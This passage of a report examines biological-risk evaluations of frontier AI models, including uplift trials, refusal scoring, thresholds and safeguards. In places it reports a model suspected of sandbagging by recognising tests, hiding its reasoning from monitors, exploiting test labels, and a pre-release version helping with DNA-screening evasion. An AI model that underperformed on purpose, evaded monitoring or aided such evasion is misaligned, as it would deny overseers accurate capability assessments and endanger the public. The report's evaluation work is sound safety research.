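| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI built the test of tacit knowledge with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Whether GPT-6 Astra passes it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. In October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that it offers only to organisations it approves. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site. OpenAI changed only which requests the model would answer and who could use it. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions on the tacit knowledge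 test, and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%.

GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% without credit for refusals, just under the 80% threshold, and 85.0% with that credit. The test has only 60 questions, so these scores correspond to 47 and 51 correct answers, and the threshold to 48. GPT-6 Astra, which has the same underlying model, had got 38, only because it refused more often.

Counting refusals as correct also introduces a bias, because it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. A model that refuses more therefore gets a more generous estimate. GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score was 90.0%, five points higher than GPT-Rosalind-6's, although the two share the same weights. A model's true score probably lies between its unadjusted and adjusted scores, which are closer together when it refuses fewer questions.

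SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the score. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. It would score 60% with no credit for refusals, 90% if refusals counted as correct, and about 86% by SecureBio's method. This method avoids guessing at the missing answers, but it could mislead if the refused questions, which are probably the most sensitive ones, are also harder or easier than the rest. Because these methods can give such different results, it is unwise to compare scores from different publications. SecureBio put GPT-6 Astra at 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, between OpenAI's two figures.

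### When a test stops being useful

OpenAI suspects that two of its four tests for High, TroubleshootingBench and the test of tacit knowledge, are saturated or nearly so, and is considering retiring them. A test is saturated when models do so well that their scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. A few flawed or ambiguous questions can keep scores from reaching 100%, so a test may be saturated at scores well below that.

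The thresholds are also rough. OpenAI's baseline for TroubleshootingBench came from 12 scientists, so the score of roughly the third-best scientist set the threshold. GPT-6 Astra beat that threshold on unpublished procedures but fell short on ProtocolQA, which deals with mistakes in well-known published ones. Compared with experts, the model therefore looked weaker on the material that should have been more familiar to it. One reason is that the 19 scientists who set the ProtocolQA baseline did much better on their test, which made the threshold higher.

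Once models score far above the human baseline, higher scores are only weak evidence of greater risk. In April 2026, after a week with two early versions of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that the model scored above the experts on every one of its knowledge tests. Nobody knows whether a model that scores three times as high as a virologist on multiple-choice questions is any more useful to a novice than one that scores twice as high. The novice may by then be held back by something else, such as poor manual skills or a lack of materials.

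### Testing for the upper thresholds

Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns novel threats, and OpenAI thinks that creative ideas and the design of new pathogens are important obstacles to creating them. It cannot reasonably test a model by having it design a pathogen, so it gave GPT-6 Astra four harmless substitute tasks. In each, the model had to predict the results of experiments that scientists had already done. The experiments concerned a viral shell, a human protein, the entry of certain viruses into mammals' cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. For three of the four tasks, OpenAI obtained unpublished data so that the model could not have seen the answers.

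GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. It came closest on the viral shell test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored almost the same. On cell entry, GPT-6 Astra's best result was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI ran the three newest tests on a helpful-only version as well as the ordinary one, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores.

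It is less clear that the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI chose them for those three tests after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. No one has shown that a model scoring 0.75 on cell entry could help design a dangerous virus, or that one scoring 0.45 could not. OpenAI's best argument concerns the human protein test, in which the model received about half of the measurements and had to predict the rest. This is easier than designing something from scratch, so a model that fails the test might well fail at the harder task too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the two tasks requiring similar skills.

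Two older tests show how testing can go wrong. In one, the model had to identify which proteins in a group of five attached to their target. Only one did, but the model was not supposed to know that. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. OpenAI retired the test partly because some interim versions of the model had learned from a label in the test software that each group had only one correct answer. The other test asked for DNA sequences and used a different AI model to judge them. OpenAI worried that a model could score well by learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, without its sequences working any better in a laboratory.

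Laboratory results from November are another reason for caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five different targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the result was not GPT-6.2's alone. Designing a protein is also a different task from picking the best of five near-identical ones. Still, someone who had seen only the 0% result in September might have expected much less from this family of models two months later.

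Anthropic has a similar problem with CB-2, because scores on separate tasks can't show whether a model could replace a leading specialist. Part of what a specialist contributes is choosing the right problem and noticing early that a plan will fail. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capability but fell short of CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty".

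The judgement about CB-2 was a best estimate, unlike the decision to activate ASL-3 in 2025, so there is some chance that the models had already crossed the threshold. A company can allow for that chance by adding protections anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models and their system card on 17 November 2026. It kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology and chemistry. According to Mowshowitz, scores since GPT-6 Astra had fallen slightly on the tests for High and risen slightly overall on the tests for Critical.

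OpenAI also said it was "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" in biology. It is developing four representative scenarios and will analyse them in detail to work out what the threats would look like and which safeguards they would require. This suggests that OpenAI expects to reach the threshold, though it did not conclude that the model was close. Doing this analysis early could shorten the halt in development that OpenAI's framework requires at Critical.

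SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The first version, tested with its classifiers off, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on a revised edition whose answers are harder to guess through shortcuts. Both scores were about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's.

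The other results were mixed. The model improved a little on a test about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge. On ReproBAIT, the railfree version's tools reached 78% to 107% of the published tools' performance, depending on the task. On Advanced Screening Evasion, it scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological capability. By contrast, in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests.

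SecureBio's most important finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request, even with their classifiers off. Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous material. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests throughout.

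Testing only the finished product would have missed this fault because the classifiers hid it. The fault mattered because attackers sometimes get past classifiers and developers switch them off for some trusted users. In both cases, the model's own refusals are the next safeguard. SecureBio found the problem in its first four days, which suggests that even brief outside testing is worthwhile, although a model that passes such a short test may still have undiscovered faults.

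Mowshowitz reports that Sequitur Research, another outside evaluator, found large improvements, unlike SecureBio. In Sequitur's test, GPT-6.2 Astra worked in a simulated laboratory, where it had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan a two-stage check of the results, a project that would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, with no human guidance after the start.

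SecureBio and Sequitur could both be right. SecureBio's tests measure what a model knows, while Sequitur's exercise measures whether it can keep a long project going, and a model can get better at one without the other. Sequitur's exercise is also closer to the second part of the Critical definition, which describes a model that completes the whole process alone. OpenAI's own four tests don't measure that. But Sequitur's simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped laboratory, and a simulated instrument may tolerate more errors than a real one. The passages Turner quotes show that OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so it has no agreed way to judge whether the large improvement on Sequitur's exercise is enough to worry about.

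### Did the model hold back?

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than it could have because it recognized that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, whether or not it made anything like a deliberate choice. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. Mowshowitz also saw possible signs of sandbagging in the model's answers to SecureBio and in some work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

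There is some basis for the suspicion that models hide their ability in tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI had also found that GPT-6 Astra, when researchers told it to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Those experiments don't show that a model of this kind hides its ability without being told to.

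One way to catch a model deliberately underperforming is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this check has become less reliable. The UK institute found that GPT-6 Astra could follow instructions about what its written reasoning should contain in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. A model might therefore recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning.

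But the scores have more ordinary explanations. OpenAI may have improved the model's ability to do long jobs more than its knowledge of biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of nine percentage points on a test of scientific work with computer tools, which fits both Sequitur's and SecureBio's results. The decline on World-Class Biology also began before GPT-6.2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.2%, a figure OpenAI corrected from 61.6%.

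According to Infobae, the correction was needed because GPT-6 Astra could search the web during the test, while the models in the comparison could not. Web access alone made a difference of 2.4 points, nearly as large as the changes between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology and screening-evasion tests. This is another reason for caution, since some of the apparent gains and losses may be noise or differences in set-up.

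Safety training could also lower scores. A model trained to be careful may give a vague answer to a sensitive question, and a grader may mark it wrong instead of counting it as a refusal. This would be a kind of holding back that OpenAI intended. Safety training cannot easily explain the lower score on screening evasion, because the railfree version had no such safeguards. The two experts' verdict that the model was uncreative is not evidence that it had got worse or was hiding anything, because OpenAI was trying out their exercise for the first time and there was no earlier result for comparison.

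The rise on the Virology Capabilities Test counts against the idea that GPT-6.2 Astra consistently hid its knowledge of dangerous biology, because the test is among the easiest of SecureBio's to recognise and the model still had one of the highest scores yet. It could still have held back selectively. The gains on general science tests are also consistent with that possibility, since a model that held back only on dangerous subjects would improve on other subjects.

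The model may have deliberately underperformed, but the results can be explained without assuming that it did. Testers could learn more by disguising a dangerous-looking task as routine work and checking whether the score rises. They could also give the model a little extra training on the task, since a sudden large improvement would suggest that it already had the ability. OpenAI already treats GPT-6.2 Astra as High, so the answer would not affect that rating. It could affect the decision about Critical, because low scores are OpenAI's main stated reason for not applying stricter rules.

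## How much do the models help people in practice?

Researchers measure uplift directly by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how both groups do on the same task. Two such trials were published in February 2026. In one, beginners with AI models did much better at biology problems on a computer than beginners without them, but in the other, which took place in a laboratory, beginners with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without.

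### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and other ordinary websites. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

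Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The staff told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

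The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success sharply or more than doubled it.

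The trial could not narrow this range because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did, however, make somewhat more partial progress, doing better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Its clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because they chose it after the trial, when the main measure had proved uninformative. Together, the results suggest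 that models from mid-2025 gave beginners modest help and probably not a great deal.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build such models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and report that funders had no authority over the design.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND complicates some readers' view that the result confirmed hands-on skill as the real barrier. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any physical work, and a good enough model could have made those choices for them.

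Sixty people requested materials, but only 29 participants used both the right materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task. Most failures had seemed to happen during the lab work, because 56 of the 60 were originally counted as having requested the right materials. But many participants had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones.

That figure may overstate beginners' manual skill, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of the tasks. Still, bad advice clearly held people back. Joe Torres, a senior author of the original trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong" (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). Newer models can give better advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found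 that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes.

### Beginners at a computer

The other trial, by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience. They worked on longer computing tasks, generally one each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

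Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. The AI group did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology exercise in which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' usual benefit came from finding such material, though a mistake in the participants' instructions makes the result harder to interpret.

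The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Many participants tried to check the models' answers, but they may have rejected good advice because they couldn't recognise it. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, although only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

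The effect is too large to dismiss as chance. But only ten people answered all the written questions, so the trial covers a wider range of problems than of people.

### What an uplift ratio measures

Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 for the accuracy of novices with AI, with a confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They describe these novices as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats their wording. The ratio of the two accuracies is smaller than the odds ratio.

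Suppose, in rounded figures, that the internet group gets 5 out of 100 questions right and the AI group gets 17 right. The ratio of accuracies is 17 divided by 5, or 3.4. The odds of a right answer are 5 to 95 (about 0.053) for the internet group and 17 to 83 (about 0.205) for the AI group, so the odds ratio is about 3.9. The published figure is a little higher because it comes from a statistical model and not from these rounded numbers. The gain is 12 percentage points, the same as a rise from 50% to 62%, but in that case the ratio of accuracies would be only 1.24.

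Ratios are even harder to interpret when graders score a written plan. Anthropic ran such a trial in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4.

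A score 2.53 times as high does not mean that an attack would be 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because graders award points for each part a plan gets right, while a real attempt fails if any essential part is wrong. For example, if a procedure has ten essential steps and a model raises the chance of getting each one right from 60% to 80%, the average score rises from 60 to 80, a ratio of 1.33. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.6% to 10.7%, a ratio of about 18.

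In this example, the score greatly understates the improvement in the plan. It could just as easily overstate it if the model always got one essential step wrong, because the plan would still fail however much the other nine steps improved. Even a perfect plan could fail when a beginner tries to carry it out, and the graders never see that attempt.

### Trained biologists and newer models

Anthropic's trials in 2026 show how a model can improve a plan without making it work. In April, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no expertise in weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, any of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes. The average was 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those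 using the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their hours over an extra day.

People with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better procedures than a control group of six who had only the internet. They made considerably fewer fatal mistakes, but nobody produced a complete procedure, and even the best contained two fatal mistakes, so none would have worked. Anthropic added that even a perfect procedure would be much harder to carry out than to write, because this work is difficult for experts too.

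In June, Anthropic reported a test of whether a model could make up for missing specialist knowledge. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, used Claude Mythos 5 on a beneficial task, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called the results the strongest evidence from any single test that the model might be approaching CB-2.

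When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better than the generalists, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Each side had only two or three teams, so the change in which side did better means little. Both exercises compared specialists with generalists, not people with and without the model, so the time saved is an estimate. No one tested whether the strategies would protect a real plant.

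Five non-expert teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic biological attack. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. People may overestimate how much a model has helped them because they can't see the mistakes in its answers. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

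In November, the AI company Reflection published a trial of its new model, Beam, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To find out how much extra risk a release would create, the company compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model, rather than with novices who had only the internet. Participants wrote a plan but did no laboratory work, and the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result. Reflection said that laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage.

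Earlier trials are now mostly of historical interest. The table lists the main ones, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plans | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Written answers about creating a biological threat | Small gains, not statistically significant |
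| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks with Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory work | Leaned towards the AI group, but too small to tell |

### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. The 2024 studies tested models that are now several generations old, and even Active Site's participants used models from the summer of 2025. Careful trials take so long that developers usually release better models before the results appear. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, one of the people who ran the Active Site trial recommends repeating such trials about every six months. This person thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run them well, not the cost.

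Hands-on skill also matters, but more for some tasks than others. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy cell looks like or how to hold a tool. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, but it was the easier part, and more than half of the internet group managed it. In October 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, warned against relying on inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The cell results fit that argument, but few people in either group completed all three central tasks.

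In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, even though much of the work depended on what they could see. Participants who used the models heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that they would have helped. Four hours of training may not have been enough to teach people how to get good answers. More practised users might have gained more, which would bring the laboratory results closer to the models' test scores.

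For ethical reasons, these trials also have to use harmless substitutes and separate tasks. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials, set up the equipment or combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to do all of that, so the trial may overstate what a beginner could achieve. On the other hand, participants had only eight weeks and could not study the subject outside their sessions or ask anyone for help, restrictions an attacker would not face. According to the GovAI post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

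### What the experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to connect these trials to the risk of an actual epidemic. The experts in its 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the survey, models already had some of those capabilities when it came out. The experts thought that safeguards on models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

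The institute then asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the Active Site trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, were closest, predicting 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it suggests that people who know the science well may still misjudge what beginners can do.

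The results did not change the forecasters' view of the danger much. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether deliberate or accidental, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median was 0.7% if, in a hypothetical repeat of the trial, 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. They did not expect such a result soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

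A developer can't use these numbers to determine how dangerous its model is. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference that the median doesn't show. The 1.5% estimate assumes that models have certain abilities, but it doesn't measure how much those abilities add to the risk.

The forecasts are more useful for deciding what evidence should matter. The forecasters thought a fivefold improvement in laboratory success justified roughly doubling their estimate of the risk, so they saw beginners' lack of skill as an important obstacle but not the only one. A company could use forecasts like these to decide before a trial starts which result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

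### Agents that use biological tools

In all these trials, a person asks a model for help and then does much of the work. Agents may change that, especially when they can operate biological tools, which are specialised AI systems for tasks such as predicting the effect of a genetic change. Using these tools often requires knowledge of both biology and programming. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief based on conversations with experts, describes two ways that combining agents with these tools could increase the danger.

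Agents could make existing tools usable by more people. An agent might choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, run the software and explain the result to someone who could do none of this alone. It might also rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. People who already have the skills could use agents to run several tools together and design something more harmful than they could by hand. The Forum calls this raising the ceiling of harm.

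The brief describes possibilities but does not measure how likely they are. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could already carry out the first steps of using such tools, but recommended further tests of the agents' ability to design things.

The human trials give some reason to expect a larger effect from agents than from chatbots. An agent depends less on its user's skill at asking questions, and a lack of that skill seems to have held novices back in both 2026 trials. In Anthropic's April trial, Claude Mythos Preview, working as an agent, wrote the virus procedure five times and averaged 4.0 fatal mistakes, about the same as the biologists who used it. In the Active Site trial, many people went wrong while choosing materials and a method, a computational step that an agent could take over.

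An agent can't do the physical work unless its user has access to an automated laboratory that accepts remote instructions. The Forum therefore recommends testing models and biological tools together, including whether an agent can carry out a long series of steps. A trial that gives participants only a chatbot would miss much of what such a system could do for them.

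## What did developers do once a threshold was crossed?

The trials leave a lot of doubt about how much AI models would help an attacker, and developers acted without waiting for researchers to resolve it. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new model had reached, or might have reached, a level of ability that called for more protection. All three released their models with extra safeguards, although none had proof that its model was dangerous.

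### The first crossings

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. But the model's knowledge of CBRN weapons had improved so much that Anthropic could not rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. The evidence included the trial in which people wrote better attack plans with Opus 4 than with the internet alone. Anthropic kept its older, lighter protections for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

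The new ASL-3 protections covered both misuse and theft. Anthropic added classifiers that read conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of weapons-related requests. It also listed more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Some required a second person to approve sensitive access, and others limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are such large files, limiting the speed gives staff time to notice someone copying them. Anthropic designed these security controls mainly to stop criminals and other non-state groups, not the most capable governments.

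OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs software for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) argued for rating it High on the grounds that earlier models had already been close to the threshold and that, although "each recent increase in capability may appear minor", several together could take a model past it.

The individual results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test. It had the best score yet on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures but was still below the experts' baseline. SecureBio's testers found it about as good as o3 at most tasks but better at those that required searching through many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

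Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and scientists from other fields. But it made mistakes that could set a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The same results could have supported rating the product below High. OpenAI chose the cautious reading and also added protections against misuse by experts, which its High threshold did not require.

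On 7 August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. This decision affected many more people, because OpenAI offered GPT-5 even to free ChatGPT users. OpenAI also sold access to outside developers, whose customers it could not see, so it let developers attach an identifier to each customer. It said it might cut off a developer who refused to do so after repeated harmful requests.

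A few days earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Google reported in the model card that Deep Think had reached the early warning threshold for CBRN uplift, which is set below the Critical Capability Level to give the company time to prepare. The model's knowledge of some stages of some attacks was enough to reach the warning threshold, but Google needed more tests to tell whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level. Google added safeguards without waiting for the results.

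Google's warning was therefore a weaker finding than OpenAI's High rating, though both led to precautions. The warning also covered only one model. Because Google assesses its models separately, the warning does not establish whether the Gemini 4 models it released in autumn 2026 reached the Critical Capability Level.

### How the safeguards work

Developers use several layers of safeguards, so a dangerous request that gets past one may still fail at the next. They train the model to refuse, run classifiers, and look for suspicious patterns across a user's whole account. They also protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen model without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing.

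OpenAI described this arrangement for ChatGPT agent in unusual detail. The company sorted biological content into three groups: help with weapons, which has almost no legitimate use; detailed help with risky dual-use work; and general scientific explanation. It trained the model to refuse the first and to give no detailed, usable help with the second. A fast classifier then checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a slower AI model assigned the content to one of the three groups, which determined whether the user could see the answer.

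OpenAI also reported how well its safeguards performed in tests. Specialists with relevant doctorates wrote prompts to elicit forbidden help, and the model, with no other protection, answered 87.9% of them safely. The fast classifier recognised 96.0% of biological content. The slower model caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in a test set that OpenAI had made deliberately difficult.

A rough calculation shows why developers add layers of safeguards. Out of 1,000 such prompts, the model alone would answer about 121 unsafely. If the two filters caught these at their published rates, they would stop about 97 and let 24 through. More could get through if prompts that bypass the model's safeguards also tend to bypass the filters, though the number could also be lower because the slower filter's test set included examples that an earlier version of it had missed.

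OpenAI also monitors accounts to catch misuse that the filters miss. It estimated that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model for weeks or months, which gives it more chances to detect them. Automated systems and human experts look for such users, and OpenAI bans them and tries to stop them from returning under other accounts. In extreme cases, it may inform the police. It also pays selected researchers to look for weaknesses and has a team that fixes them.

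These systems also stop harmless requests. When OpenAI's slower filter flagged an example in the difficult test set as dangerous, it was wrong about 35% of the time. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking some safe answers to missing dangerous ones.

In ordinary use, the share of false alarms could be much higher, because few people ask for anything dangerous. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 biology conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches 84 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 999 harmless conversations along with the 84 dangerous ones, so 92% of its alarms would be false. A developer can reduce that share by making the filter more precise or by letting more dangerous requests through, and outsiders who see only the number of blocks cannot tell which it has done.

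### What the safeguards cost

Classifiers cost money to run because they process so much text. In the January 2026 essay, Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of the total cost of inference, the computing work of answering users, for some of Anthropic's models. He acknowledged that this reduced the company's profit margins, and worried that other companies could save money by removing their classifiers. OpenAI's two-step design reduces the cost because the slower filter processes only conversations that the fast one has identified as being about biology.

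Some customers also give up privacy. A system that looks for patterns across many requests needs a record of them, so Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default. Some businesses do not want a supplier to store their data, and Anthropic has developed an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records held in the customer's own systems. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, a few large customers were testing it privately in November 2026.

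The harm to scientists is harder to put in money, because nobody records the experiments that blocked answers delay. It grew in 2026, when Anthropic went from blocking a few weapons-related questions to blocking questions about most of biology on its best public model.

### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that protect computer systems. On 9 June it released a successor as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and anyone can use it. Mythos went at first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

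When a classifier on Fable detects a request in a restricted area, it sends the request to an older, weaker model, and the user gets that model's answer instead of a refusal. At launch, this happened to almost every question about biology, which severely restricted biologists' use of Fable. Most users would hardly have noticed, since Anthropic reported that over 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch.

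Anthropic said at the launch that it had gone so far beyond its earlier classifiers because it was concerned that well-funded groups might use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. On one gene therapy prediction task, Mythos models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, beat AI systems built specifically for working with proteins. The company warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

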